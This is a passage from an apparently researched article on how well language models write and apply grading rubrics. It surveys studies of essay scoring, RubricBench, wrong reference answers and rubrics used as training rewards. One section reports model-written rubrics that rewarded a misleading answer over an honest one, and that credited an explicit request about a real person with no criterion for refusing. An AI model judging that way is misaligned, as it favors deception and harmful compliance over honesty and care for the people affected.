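| Two people | 88.6% | 0.40 |
| Mode 1 and a person | 86.5% | 0.40 |
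| Mode 2 and a person | 85.2% | 0.44 |
| Mode 3 and a person | 85.5% | 0.43 |
| Mode 4 and a person | 86.8% | 0.41 |
| Mode 5 and a person | 87.4% | 0.41 |

Leelawat and Griffin chose Mode 5, which was almost as close to the human graders as they were to each other. But Mode 5's advantage over Mode 1 is only 0.9 points, and Mode 4's is 0.3. Reordering the parts of Mode 1 made a bigger difference, 1.3 points. The fairest comparison may be between Modes 3 and 5, because the printed grading prompts for both leave out the case solution. The rubric added 1.9 points in that comparison.

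These results are weak evidence about rubrics that a model writes from scratch. People had supplied the reference answers and graded two or three examples at each level, so GPT-4.1 mostly had to put an existing standard into words. The table also gives only the size of the differences, not their direction, so it doesn't show whether any mode was more generous than the human graders.

### How two criteria can drive a total

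Human rubrics also affect total scores. In Park and Han's study of Korean essays, three readers used a 100-point rubric to score six essays by students and 24 by language models. The models' essays averaged 71.79 points, 18.35 more than the students' average of 53.44.

Two of the 16 criteria account for 8.19 points of this gap, or 44.7%. The first is spelling and standard usage. An essay earns 10 points if its errors number less than 1% of its word count, 5 points from 1% to just under 3%, and 0 at 3% or more. In a 500-word essay, the fifth error therefore lowers the score by 5 points, and the next nine don't lower it further. Every reader gave the models' essays the full 10 points, while the students' essays averaged 5.28. The second criterion gives 5 points for a suitably formal style and 0 otherwise. The models averaged 4.86 and the students 1.39.

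The students scored higher than the models for creative content, averaging 4.44 points out of 10 compared with 1.39, and for natural Korean phrasing, though the readers disagreed about both criteria. Someone who saw only the totals would conclude that the models wrote better essays, without learning that much of the difference was in spelling and style. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), a study of student answers in economics and medical education, also found that a summed score can hide differences on single criteria.

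Changing the weights would not easily reverse the result, though, because the models lead on 12 of the 16 criteria. Without the two formal criteria, the models would still lead by 67% to 55% on the remaining 85 points. Creative content would have to be worth about 70 points instead of 10 for the two averages to be equal.

New weights can more easily reverse the order of two competitors with similar scores. With the original weights, the essays by Llama 3.1 averaged 69.44 and those by Solar, another language model, averaged 67.67. Park and Han recalculated the totals with content, organization and expression counting a third each, instead of 40, 10 and 50 points. Solar then led by 72.31 to 72.02. The new weights also widened the gap between the models and the students to about 23 points, because organization, where the students were weak, counted for more.

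The weights in this rubric were not neutral, because the readers chose them after learning which essays in an earlier batch came from models. They gave half the points to expression, which has 10 points out of 45 in the national framework they adapted. The study included only six student essays, two from each school level, so it can't establish how students compare with models in general, but it does show how much of a gap in scores can come from a few criteria.

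### Partial credit and strictness

The same written rubric can produce different grades when the grader's instructions about partial credit change. *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (Sapkota and Murshed, 2026) tested this with six models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which graded 28 students' answers to a seven-question discrete mathematics exam. A strict prompt required explicit evidence and complete justifications. A liberal prompt, added after the strict one proved too harsh, allowed credit for valid ideas despite poor notation or presentation.

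The liberal prompt brought all six models closer to the human grades. Gemini 3.1 Pro's average error on the exam total fell from 12.66 points to 8.00, and Claude Opus 4.7's fell from 16.29 to 11.14. These errors are still large because, judging from the published figures, the human totals ranged over only about 30 points.

The liberal prompt had little effect on how at least three of the models ranked the students. Claude Opus 4.7's correlation with the human totals went from 0.48 to 0.46, and the correlations for both versions of ChatGPT 5.5 changed by 0.03 or less. Gemini 3.1 Pro's correlation fell from 0.58 to 0.34, even though its average error with the liberal prompt was the smallest of the six. A teacher who looked only at the errors would have missed this drop, though with 28 students it could be due to chance.

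Yes-or-no criteria avoid the question of partial credit and seem to be easier to apply. *Autorubric* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash matched the human rating 87% of the time on a yes-or-no criterion for factual accuracy, but only 38% to 58% of the time on criteria with several levels, where it was within one level 85% to 93% of the time. However, there was only one yes-or-no criterion, factual accuracy may be easier to judge than the other criteria, and a grader has fewer wrong options to choose from when there are only two options in total.

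When a rubric gives full or no marks for each step, a nearly correct step can earn nothing. In *Rubric Is All You Need*, Pathak, Nakka and colleagues (2025) found that this depends on how the grader applies the rubric. They used such a rubric to grade 80 students' answers to a Java programming exam worth 35 marks. When a model received the whole rubric at once, it graded about 3 marks higher than the human graders on average. When it received one step at a time, it graded 11.5 marks lower, and its correlation with the human grades fell from 0.91 to 0.74. Pathak and colleagues explain that the model became stricter when it had only one step to consider, while the human graders had been fairly lenient.

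Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, also found that a model graded more generously when it considered all the criteria together. They had GPT-4o check whether AI-written texts followed a list of instructions, and it said yes too readily when all the yes-or-no questions were in one prompt. Using separate prompts made it stricter and, in this case, raised its agreement with human graders from 0.17 to 0.46, as measured by Kendall's tau (which is 1 if two graders put every pair of answers in the same order and about 0 if their orders are unrelated). Splitting up a rubric thus seems to make grading stricter, which helps only if the grader was too generous before.

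Human graders also invent partial credit. In the Korean study, 47 of the 1,440 scores fell between the levels the rubric described. Park and Han rounded them all down and then all up, and the average for each group of essays moved by less than 1.6 points.

### Short or detailed rubrics

Teachers could save much of the effort of writing a rubric if a short one worked as well as a long one. In *Do We Need a Detailed Rubric for Automated Essay Scoring*, Yoshida (2025) used four small or medium-sized models from 2024 to compare three prompts on 12,100 essays from TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. The prompts contained either the official 375-word rubric, a 78-word summary, or only a scale from 0 to 5.

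For three of the models, either rubric was better than none, and the full rubric had almost no advantage over the summary. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3 70B agreed with the experts slightly more with the full rubric. The differences were statistically significant, as even tiny differences can be with 12,100 essays, but they were less than 0.01 in quadratic weighted kappa, too small to matter. GPT-4o mini showed no significant difference between the two rubrics.

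As the rubric got longer and more detailed, Gemini 1.5 Flash gave higher scores, which were further from the experts' scores. Yoshida suspects that the longer prompt made the model follow instructions less well, and notes that a stronger model in the same series might behave differently.

The essays in this test require general qualities such as organization and good English, which a model can recognize from a short description. The kappa values were only around 0.6, while experts typically reach 0.8 to 0.9 with each other, so the extra 300 words in the rubric did not bring the models to expert-level agreement.

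Detail seems to matter more when the graders' expectations are unusual. In *The application of GPT-4 in grading design university students' assignment* (Huang, Willems and Poon, 2024), GPT-4 graded 20 posters by ten design students in Singapore. At first, GPT-4 had only three headings with short descriptions and maximum points, and the intraclass correlation between its grades and the average of two instructors' grades was about 0.26. The correlation rose to 0.57 when GPT-4 had the instructors' full rubric, and to 0.73 when it also had one poster that both instructors considered good.

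The numbers are small. The intraclass correlation between the two instructors, an architect and an engineer, was only 0.17. With the rubric and the example, GPT-4 agreed much more closely with the engineer (0.77) than with the architect (0.52). A more detailed rubric may therefore have led GPT-4 to follow one instructor's taste more than a shared standard.

Examples in a rubric don't always help either. Huynh and colleagues had GPT-4o grade school essays using scoring guides with 10 to 18 sample essays, then again with the samples cut to three. GPT-4o's agreement with the human graders fell from 0.44 to 0.39 on one essay task but rose from 0.63 to 0.64 on another. Only the first task's guide explained why each sample had received its score, so the researchers suggest that these explanations may have mattered more than the number of samples.

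### General rubrics and rubrics for one question

A general rubric can be reused for a whole course, unlike a question-specific one, which has to be written for each question. Pathak and colleagues compared the two on the Java exam and on 150 solutions to 25 algorithm problems from a practice website. In both cases, several language models graded each solution and the program combined their scores.

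| Rubric | Correlation with human grades, Java exam | Correlation with human grades, algorithm problems |
|---|---|---|
| General | 0.904 | 0.562 |
| Question-specific | 0.900 | 0.825 |

On the Java exam, students filled in a template that left little room for different approaches, so a general rubric was enough. The algorithm problems allow more variety. In one, the program must check whether two words contain the same letters. It can count each letter in both words or sort the words and compare them, and the question-specific rubric lists separate steps for each method. With a general rubric, the models have to infer which steps matter.

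The size of this advantage is uncertain, because the human graders used the question-specific rubric too. A model with the same rubric will be closer to their grades than a model with a different one, even if both rubrics are equally good. For the algorithm problems, the models with the question-specific rubric also had an extra step that identified the student's method.

Question-specific criteria are also riskier when a model writes them because, unlike a general criterion such as "the program is correct", they can contain factual mistakes. This happened in the *RubricBench* example, where the model-written rubric passed the misleading answer and failed the honest one.

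## When the model decides what counts as a correct answer

In the Arizona experiment, GPT-4 always had the instructor's answers, so it never had to work out the right ones itself. Impey and colleagues say in their conclusions that GPT-4's rubric did not give good results without the instructor's answer, but they publish no figures for this. A teacher who gives a chatbot only the question and asks for a rubric can therefore take little reassurance from the Arizona grades, because any mistake in the chatbot's own answer becomes part of the grading standard.

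### Who writes the answer, the rubric and the grade

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, print a mistake of this kind. It comes from MT-Bench, a set of test questions for chatbots, for which GPT-4 wrote some of the reference answers. One question asks for the area of the triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). The formula is

area = ½ |x₁(y₂ − y₃) + x₂(y₃ − y₁) + x₃(y₁ − y₂)|,

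which gives ½ |0 − 3 − 3| = 3. GPT-4 wrote +3 for the middle term, got an area of 0, and concluded that the three points lie on a line.

Suppose a mathematics teacher sets this question and writes the reference answer, and a model writes only the rubric, as in Arizona. A factual mistake in the rubric can still be detected, because a criterion such as "concludes that the points lie on a line" would contradict the teacher's answer, which is in the same grading prompt.

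If a model writes both the answer and the rubric, comparing them is no longer a useful check. The two will probably match because the model derived one from the other, so a match isn't evidence that either is right. A separate grader may still notice the mistake by solving the problem or by wondering why most of the class got 3.

When one model writes the answer, writes the rubric and grades with it, the only check on the answer is the model's own work while grading. It may get a calculation right the second time, since arithmetic slips vary between attempts. But if the model misunderstands the topic, it will probably do so at all three stages. Its grades would still be consistent and its reasons would fit the rubric, so a teacher who read a few of them might see nothing wrong.

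### One wrong key and many careless mistakes

Suppose 200 students answer the triangle question, where the correct answer is 3. Of these, 120 answer 3, ten make the same mistake as GPT-4 and answer 0, and 70 answer something else. A grader who has the right answer key but misreads one answer in 20 gives about ten wrong grades. A grader who reads every answer correctly but has a key that lists 0 as the answer gives 130 wrong grades, because the 120 correct students get no credit and the ten who made the mistake get full marks.

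A second careless grader would misread different answers, so comparing the two sets of grades would expose many of the mistakes. But two careful graders using the same wrong key would agree on all 200 grades, and this perfect reliability would make the wrong grades look trustworthy.

For students who gave the same answer, the error in each grade is b + eᵢ, where b comes from the answer key and eᵢ from the grader's carelessness. If the careless errors are independent, with mean zero and standard deviation σ, averaging n grades reduces their effect to σ/√n but leaves b unchanged.

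A wrong answer key is easier to fix than careless grading because, once someone finds the mistake, one correction repairs every grade. The mistake is also hard to ignore if 120 students make the same complaint.

Using several models as graders helps less than one might hope, because they tend to make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares a cheaper kind of automatic judge, called Jev, with three language models. Jev made 92 errors on a sample from HealthBench, the collection of health conversations with physicians' rubrics. On those items, 55.8% of the language models' verdicts repeated Jev's error, about twice the 27.5% that independent errors would produce. On tasks with several score levels, the median of the three models' scores matched Jev's wrong score in 82 of the 84 cases in which Jev was wrong but confident. (When four judges all reject a human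 label, the label itself may sometimes be the mistake.)

Human graders disagree more visibly. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes a Thai bar exam answer that three examiners gave 1, 7 and 8 points. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.4 Pro gave it 5.5, 6 and 5.5. The examiner who gave 1 point objected that the answer left out the section of the law that decides the case. All three models noticed the omission too, but judged the reasoning acceptable. The averages are close, at 5.3 for the examiners and 5.7 for the models. But the spread in the examiners' scores shows that they disagree about how much the omission matters, so someone can settle the question. Someone who saw only the models' nearly identical scores would have no reason to raise it, even if the strict examiner is right.

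### Grading questions the grader cannot answer

Krumdick and colleagues tested how much a model's grading depends on knowing the answer. They had six models answer 200 questions in mathematics, reasoning, business and finance. Human analysts with reference answers labeled each of the 1,200 responses as correct or incorrect. The researchers then paired correct responses with incorrect ones and had five of the models pick the correct response in each pair. Each model did this without a reference answer, with one it had written itself, and with one written or corrected by a person.

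The table shows agreement with the human labels for the two strongest models, measured by Cohen's kappa.

| Grader | Questions | No reference | Own reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | All | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| GPT-4o | Those it had answered correctly | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4o | Those it had answered wrongly | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | All | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.87 |
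| Llama 3.3 70B | Those it had answered correctly | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Those it had answered wrongly | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.80 |

Letting GPT-4o write its own reference answers raised kappa from 0.47 to 0.64 overall, but all of the improvement came from questions that GPT-4o could answer. On the others, kappa was only 0.14, with a margin of error of 0.17, so it can't be distinguished from chance. GPT-4o reached 0.80 on these same questions with a human reference, so the responses weren't especially hard to grade. With that reference, it only had to compare each response with the right answer, not find the answer first.

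The reference answer can matter more than the choice of grader. When the models graded one response at a time, the small model Qwen 2.5 7B reached a kappa of 0.63 using human-written reference answers, while the much stronger GPT-4o reached 0.52 using its own.

The human references helped mainly because they were correct. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, kappa was 0.69 with human references and 0.61 with GPT-4o's own answers after people had verified them, not a significant difference. When Krumdick and colleagues altered the human references to make them wrong, kappa fell to 0.21, lower than with no reference (0.46) or a reference for an unrelated question (0.50). Wrong references also occur in practice, as Krumdick and colleagues found when they checked 40 GPT-4 references in MT-Bench and 15 were wrong or inconsistent.

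These models date from 2024, and current ones can answer many more of the questions. The weakness should therefore affect fewer questions now, but it will still affect those a model can't answer, which are often where a teacher most needs help. For example, *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) reports that the models that took a Polish legal exam averaged below 40% accuracy on its legal substance, and that another language model's grades differed substantially from the human examiners' grades.

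A reference answer is less useful when many answers are acceptable. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, had models look for errors in AI-written text and varied only what the models could see. On questions with a single answer, a reference helped. For summaries of news articles, showing the article made the models' complaints more precise, but adding a correct reference summary removed 82% of that gain. Showing the reference alone was no better than showing neither. This is probably because a good summary can include different facts from the reference, and the models may treat the differences as errors. The same could happen with the open-ended questions in the Arizona history course, where the reference answer is one of many that deserve full marks.

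### RubricBench

When a request has no single right answer, the rubric defines what counts as a good response. *RubricBench*, published in March 2026, tests how well models write such rubrics. It consists of 1,147 pairs of responses to requests covering chat, instruction following, science and mathematics, programming, and safety. People marked one response in each pair as better. A model acting as the judge then tries to pick the same one, so guessing would be right half the time.

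The judge works without a rubric, with a rubric it wrote itself, or with a human rubric. For the human rubrics, two annotators independently wrote yes-or-no criteria for each request, and a senior reviewer merged them. Most rubrics have four to six criteria. Neither the annotators nor the models saw the responses when they wrote their rubrics. The last two columns of the table use the same judge and the same pairs, so they differ only in who wrote the rubric.

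| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |

The models' own rubrics raised accuracy by 2 to 7 percentage points, and the human rubrics raised it by another 22 to 28. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, did much better with human rubrics than Gemini 3 Pro did with its own.

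Neither using more model-written rubrics nor revising them closed the gap. GPT-4o-mini was right 48.0% of the time with four of its own rubrics per request and 46.8% with 32. Having the models revise their rubrics changed accuracy by about a point at most, and sometimes lowered it. But with only two human criteria, picked at random, Gemini 3 Flash was right 75.4% of the time, and with eight it reached 85.3%. Extra attempts would help if the models sometimes included the criteria that mattered, so these results suggest that they nearly always left them out.

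The overlap figures fit this explanation. Five methods of writing rubrics with a model recovered between 26% and 54% of the human criteria, and 54% to 76% of the criteria they produced had no human counterpart. These figures depend on a strict matching rule, which counted two criteria as a match only if they would accept and reject essentially the same responses. CheckEval, the method that recovered the largest share of human criteria, starts from general criteria that people have chosen.

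People had trouble with the model-written rubrics too. On 100 of the pairs, two experienced annotators picked the better response 92.0% of the time with the human rubrics but 61.0% with rubrics written by Gemini. Gemini's own accuracy fell from 83.0% to 54.0% on the same pairs. The sample is small, but the annotators' 31-point drop is too large to be chance. A teaching assistant who has to follow a model-written rubric closely may therefore give the wrong grade even when they could have recognized the better answer without it.

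### A false claim and an invented interest rate

In the programming example mentioned earlier, the impossible request was for code that translates any query in SQL, a common database language, into the language of MongoDB, another database. The misleading response claims to handle every case but contains only a partial translator, while the honest one offers to handle a defined subset, as the human rubric requires. The model-written rubric requires code that handles "all the cases", so the honest response fails for being incomplete.

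The second example is a badly worded question about savings, "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings", which gives no interest rate. At 3% a year, compounded annually, 120,000 grows to about 291,000 in 30 years, and at 5% to about 519,000. One response asks for the rate, and the other assumes 3% and calculates a result. The human rubric requires a response to point out the missing information, ask for it, and avoid guessing. The model-written rubric checks whether the arithmetic is correct for whatever rate the response assumes, so the response that assumes 3% passes, and the one that asks for the rate fails because it contains no number.

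In both examples, the request assumes something false, and the model built its rubric on the same assumption. A teacher could have the same problem with a flawed exam question. If a physics problem leaves out a mass that students need, a rubric based only on the question's wording will give marks to a student who confidently answers with a number and none to the student who noticed the omission.

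The effect was strongest in the safety pairs, where the better response is often a refusal. Gemini 3 Flash was right on only 25.3% of these pairs with its own rubrics, compared with 91.3% with human rubrics. Random choice would have scored 50%, so its own rubrics usually led it to the wrong response. In one pair, the user requested explicit content about a real person, and the model-written rubric gave credit for the requested details but had no criterion for refusing.

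### Whether the hard pairs explain the gap

*RubricBench* includes a pair of responses only if the request had several requirements, the worse response was more impressive on the surface, or a correct-looking result could hide faulty reasoning. A worse response counted as more impressive if, for example, it was at least one and a half times as long, better formatted, or more confident in tone. Such pairs are useful for finding weaknesses, but results on them overstate how often the weaknesses matter. If one in five ordinary pairs were this hard, and the choice of rubric made no difference to the rest, a gap of 25 points would shrink to 5.

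*Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence both for and against this objection. It tested GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, on three other collections of response pairs that nobody had filtered this way. With its own rubrics, the model averaged 78.5% accuracy on these collections, compared with 59.0% on *RubricBench*, so the selection does make model-written rubrics look worse. But the model averaged 87.0% on the same three collections without any rubric, so writing one first lowered its accuracy by 8.5 points. These collections have no human rubrics, so the gap between human and model-written rubrics on ordinary pairs remains unknown.

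Rubrics written by a newer model didn't help either. On *RubricBench*, GPT-5.4 was right 61.1% of the time without a rubric and 60.3% with its own. The averages for five other judges were 57.4% and 57.3%. The small benefit that *RubricBench* found from model-written rubrics may therefore depend on the prompt. In this test, Gemini 3 Flash was right on 50.0% of the safety pairs with its own rubrics, twice the rate that *RubricBench* reports for it.

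Sun and colleagues then nearly matched the human rubrics using a different method. They gave GPT-OSS-120B pairs of responses, with one marked as better, and asked for criteria that would tell the two apart. From about 36,600 examples, they built a bank of roughly 1,000 criteria and calculated a weight for each. For a new request, their program picks six criteria from the bank without seeing the responses. GPT-OSS-120B was right 82.8% of the time with these criteria and 83.1% with the human rubrics.

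Accuracy depended on the weights, falling to 64.3% when every selected criterion counted equally. GPT-4 also divided the points equally in its published astronomy rubrics, although the comparison is loose because those criteria were specific to one question.

This result shows that a model can apply good criteria and help find them, but not that it can do so without human judgment. The examples came from HelpSteer3, a collection in which people had already chosen the better response. *RubricBench* also took some of its pairs from HelpSteer3. Sun and colleagues removed examples whose text overlapped with the test, but the training examples and some of the test pairs may still reflect the same annotators' tastes. The method might work less well in a course where the instructor wants something different.

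### Rubrics as training rewards

AI developers also use rubrics to train models, where a mistake in the rubric can have larger consequences. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to the same question, a grader scores them, and training makes the model more likely to write answers like the high-scoring ones. A computer can often check the final answer to a mathematics or programming problem, but it usually can't check medical advice, so developers have a language model grade the advice with a rubric.

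In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared rubrics written with and without a reference answer. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 3,500 questions from HealthBench. It wrote 16 answers to each question, and GPT-4o-mini scored them. The researchers then tested each trained model on 1,000 other HealthBench questions, using the physicians' rubrics.

| How the grader scored answers during training | Test score |
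|---|---|
| No rubric or reference answer | 23.9% |
| Reference answer only | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Human rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

Basing the rubrics on reference answers raised the score by 3.9 points, roughly level with the human rubrics. The table has no margins of error, so the 1.1-point difference between the last two rows may not mean anything. This agrees with the Arizona result that a model can write a useful rubric when someone else supplies the answer. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on grading legal answers, notes that model-written rubrics have so far fallen short of experts' rubrics, but that the models in those comparisons had no reference solution.

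The choice of model that writes the rubric also matters. In another comparison, Gunjal and colleagues had six models write rubrics without reference answers. Training with GPT-4o's rubrics led to a score of 34.2%, less than a point below the score with human rubrics, while o3-mini's rubrics led to 32.4%. Replacing o3-mini with GPT-4o therefore raised the score about half as much as giving o3-mini the reference answers did. Even without a reference answer, a model-written rubric was much better than no rubric. The contrast with *RubricBench* may be partly due to the task. A training reward needs to be right only on average over thousands of answers, many of which differ in obvious ways, while *RubricBench* requires the right choice between two responses that are hard to tell apart.

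*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) reports a similar advantage for rubrics about scientific writing. Rubrics separated human from AI writing better when the model writing them was given the human authors' continuation of the text than when it was given only the context. This result is partly circular, since a rubric based on a particular text will tend to favor that text.

A rubric based on a reference answer also copies the answer's mistakes. Gunjal and colleagues include a question that asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with too much acid in his blood should get in the first four hours. The usual formula gives 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 milliequivalents for a full correction, but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150, for safety. The model-written rubric makes this number an essential criterion with a weight of 5, out of a total of 22 for the positive criteria. Whether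 or not 150 is the best dose, the rubric contains no calculation that leads to it, so a grader without medical knowledge can't check it. Gunjal and colleagues describe their reference answers as substitutes for expert guidance, and say that they may have been written by experts or by stronger language models, in which case a model has again decided what is correct.

Training applies a faulty criterion repeatedly and changes the model to satisfy it, whereas a student meets the criterion once and the class can complain about it. Kumar and colleagues measured a smaller version of this problem, in which a model revised its own answers after feedback from a judge. On a test of following instructions, the answers initially met 84% of the requirements. After feedback from a judge that hadn't seen the instructions, they met only 70%, and each further round made the result worse. When the researchers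 asked the model to revise without feedback, its answers met 87%.

Developers can limit the damage by using a rubric only for what a computer can't check. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of research on rubrics, describes a study that used checkable answers for closed problems and rubrics for open-ended questions. The combination worked better than either alone.

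### Errors in human answer keys

Human rubrics contain mistakes too. In *RubricBench*, Sun and colleagues describe a request for a polite email saying that the user has no partners yet and will follow up later. One response says just that. The other is twice as long and brings up language practice sessions, which the user hadn't mentioned. People preferred the short one, but the human rubric gave credit for completeness, which led the judge to pick the long one. With human rubrics, the judge picked the wrong response in 194 of the 1,147 pairs. Some of these errors were probably the judge's own, and Sun and colleagues attribute a few to wrong labels.

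Experts can also require too much. *FinAutoRubric* notes that the expert rubrics in one of its three finance benchmarks list many facts that the questions don't ask for. A complete answer then loses points, just as a good essay did under GPT-4's originality criterion.

A capable grader might notice such mistakes. When Krumdick and colleagues gave models deliberately wrong reference answers, the models usually rejected correct responses, but sometimes a model pointed out the error and graded the response correctly. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) found that models often don't follow a reference answer that conflicts with what they learned in training. The study treats this as a failure because the models' task was to grade by the reference. If a teacher's key is wrong and the model is right, the same behavior keeps students from losing marks for correct answers.

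If a model always overrules the answer key when they disagree, it improves the key only if the model is wrong less often than the key. Let k be the share of questions with a wrong key and m the share the model would answer wrongly, and suppose the errors are independent. Overruling then repairs k(1 − m) of the keys and spoils m(1 − k), a net gain of k − m. On a test of 100 questions with three wrong keys, a model that is wrong on 10% of questions would repair about three keys and spoil about ten. A model that is wrong on 1% would repair about three and spoil about one.

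By this calculation, GPT-4o should not have overruled the keys to the finance questions that Krumdick and colleagues used. It answered 32% of the questions wrongly, while the researchers had verified each reference answer at least twice. The best models of 2026 make far fewer mistakes on questions like these, so in subjects with definite answers the model may now be more reliable than the key, especially if a teacher wrote the key in a hurry. But the calculation assumes that the model's errors are independent of the key's. If the teacher used a chatbot to write the key, a similar model may make the same mistake when it grades, and no disagreement will reveal the error.

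## How teachers review, revise and test model-written rubrics

Teachers can catch many faults in a model-written rubric by editing it and trying it on real answers before it affects anyone's grade. Most studies of this process record teachers' opinions of the drafts, and far fewer check the grades.

### Teachers' opinions of the drafts

In *AI-Generated Rubric Interfaces*, Riahi, Patukale and colleagues (2026) studied 25 middle- and high-school teachers at workshops in summer 2025. The teachers wrote a rubric by hand for a programming task, generated another with MagicSchool, an AI tool for schools, and used the generated one to assess a sample program. They said they rarely write rubrics from scratch because it takes too long, and several found the middle levels hardest to describe.

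On a scale from 1 to 5, the teachers gave the generated rubrics 4.13 for clear differences between levels, 4.00 for fit with the assignment's goals, 3.94 for clearly written criteria and 3.50 for language suitable for the students' age. The lowest rating, 2.75, was for how easily they could add, remove or revise criteria. All the averages are multiples of one sixteenth, so probably only 16 teachers answered. The low rating concerns the software more than the drafts, but a teacher who can't easily change a draft is more likely to use it as it is. In *CoGrader* (2025), an instructor who tried another tool also wanted to edit the criteria directly, because the model sometimes misunderstood requests for changes.

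These ratings don't show that two teachers would give the same program the same level. One generated rubric for a program that draws a brick wall has four levels for each of six criteria. A "proficient" brick has "minor inaccuracies" in color, line ends or size, and a "developing" one has "noticeable errors", so a brick that is slightly too long could fit either level. Some teachers also noticed that the tool had made an optional feature a main criterion and that its grades were harsher than theirs. Several wanted to try it on weak or incorrect work before relying on it.

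In *AI as a Teaching Partner*, Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2025) followed 21 Washington State teachers who used a platform called Colleague AI with their classes for seven weeks. Of the 19 who used its assessment feature, 13 returned survey forms. Over 60% said they could use the generated rubrics, mostly after minor changes. None reported major changes, 7% (about one teacher) couldn't use the rubrics, and roughly a quarter hadn't tried them. The lack of major changes may mean that the drafts were good, or that teachers had little time to edit near the end of the school year. Four of the nine authors work for the company that makes the platform.

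The same teachers were much less satisfied with the scores. Many said the scores were inconsistent or didn't match the rubric. The model sometimes used different point scales for different students, or took off points for something unrelated to the task. A rubric that teachers consider nearly ready to use can still lead to grades they don't trust. Teachers mostly used the written comments as a first draft of feedback and set the final grades themselves, although 42% didn't find the comments useful.

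### Blind comparisons

Teachers who know that a model wrote a rubric may judge it more harshly or more kindly. The graders in the business school study by Patel and colleagues, for example, compared the model's rubrics with their own. No published study seems to have had teachers rate human-written and model-written coursework rubrics without knowing which were which.

The closest comparison comes from medical education. In an objective structured clinical examination, students go through a series of stations, each with a short task such as explaining a medical error to a colleague. An examiner scores them with an assessment grid, a rubric that lists what they should do. *Large language model-generated versus teacher-written objective structured clinical examination stations* (Szychowiak, Wong-So and colleagues, 2026) compared five stations written by GPT-4o with five written by a medical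 teacher on the same topics. Seven physicians rated the stations without knowing who had written each one. The table shows how many of the seven agreed that a station was good enough for students.

| Station | Teacher-written | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Acute coronary syndrome | 6 | 2 |
| Severe pneumonia | 7 | 3 |
| Emergency antibiotics | 4 | 5 |
| Medical errors and complaints | 7 | 2 |
| Acid–base disorders | 7 | 2 |

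By majority vote, all five of the teacher's stations were ready to use, but only one of GPT-4o's was. Most of GPT-4o's clinical situations seemed realistic. Its assessment grids were a main weakness because they sometimes didn't match the learning objectives, the clinical data or the instructions for the person playing the patient.

GPT-4o's stations took a median of 29 minutes less to produce. However, the prompt took 24 hours to develop, so GPT-4o would save time overall only after about 50 stations, not counting the time needed to correct them.

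The study is small, and the same teacher developed the prompt and wrote the human stations. GPT-4o dates from 2024. The physicians rated whole stations, so their ratings don't isolate the grids, and they judged GPT-4o's text without the corrections a teacher would normally make. Still, another study, *AI-Driven Objective Structured Clinical Examination Generation in Digital Health Education*, found similar problems when it compared three ways of using GPT-4o, without any human-written stations. According to Szychowiak and colleagues, GPT-4o often failed to write grid items that were observable, distinct and detailed enough for examiners to score consistently.

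Models did better in *Using ChatGPT in Psychiatry to Design Script Concordance Tests*, in which 102 residents and teaching physicians rated three tests by ChatGPT and three by experts about equally. Only 49% correctly guessed the origin of one expert-written test. These tests ask how new information affects a diagnosis or treatment, and the scoring normally comes from a panel of experts who take the test, so test writers don't have to describe good and bad answers, which may be the harder part of the work.

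### Two instructors' own trials

In the blog post *Using ChatGPT to create teaching materials*, a psychology lecturer describes using GPT-4 to write a rubric for a 1,500-word essay on the history of psychology. The course has 700 students and 10 or 11 markers. The lecturer gave GPT-4 the essay questions and asked for six criteria in three groups. GPT-4 then wrote seven levels for each criterion.

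The lecturer was impressed by how close the criteria were to the existing ones, but found two problems. One was that the top level for writing required "flawless" work. The lecturer had once written a similar rule and realized that anyone who followed it would have to mark down a superb essay for a single typo. When asked not to specify a number of errors, GPT-4 changed "flawless" to "pristine and polished". The lecturer considered this better, though a strict marker could still read "pristine" as "flawless".

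GPT-4's rubric also required current sources, which doesn't suit essays about history. After a second request, GPT-4 revised the requirement to "both historical and current" sources. The lecturer planned to rewrite this by hand, because the right balance depends on the essay question. The final rubric would combine edited parts of several GPT-4 versions with parts of the old rubric that had worked well, and the teaching team would review it before students saw it.

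Neither request addressed a weakness in the lower levels. The lecturer finds it hard to distinguish "poor" from "very poor", and GPT-4 separated the two mostly with adjectives. In its first version, writing with "severe errors" is poor and writing with "pervasive errors" is very poor.

Ragsdale (2025), in *AI to Co-Create Grading Rubrics*, tried ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot on homework for an introductory statistics course. ChatGPT did better. It often gave sensible point breakdowns for multi-step problems and correct answers to calculations. But it misnumbered some problems and invented hypothetical answers to questions that depended on a graph, a dataset or an article. Some answers were incomplete, such as advice to "use the median" without giving the median's value.

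Ragsdale had already prepared her own solutions, so she could find these errors. She corrected the numbering and the answers, then gave three undergraduate assistants the edited key and one written entirely by a person. They preferred the human-written key overall but liked the clearer point breakdowns in the edited one. Refining the prompt took about an hour, and she could reuse the prompt for other assignments, but checking each key still took "quite a bit of time".

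### Why criteria change during grading

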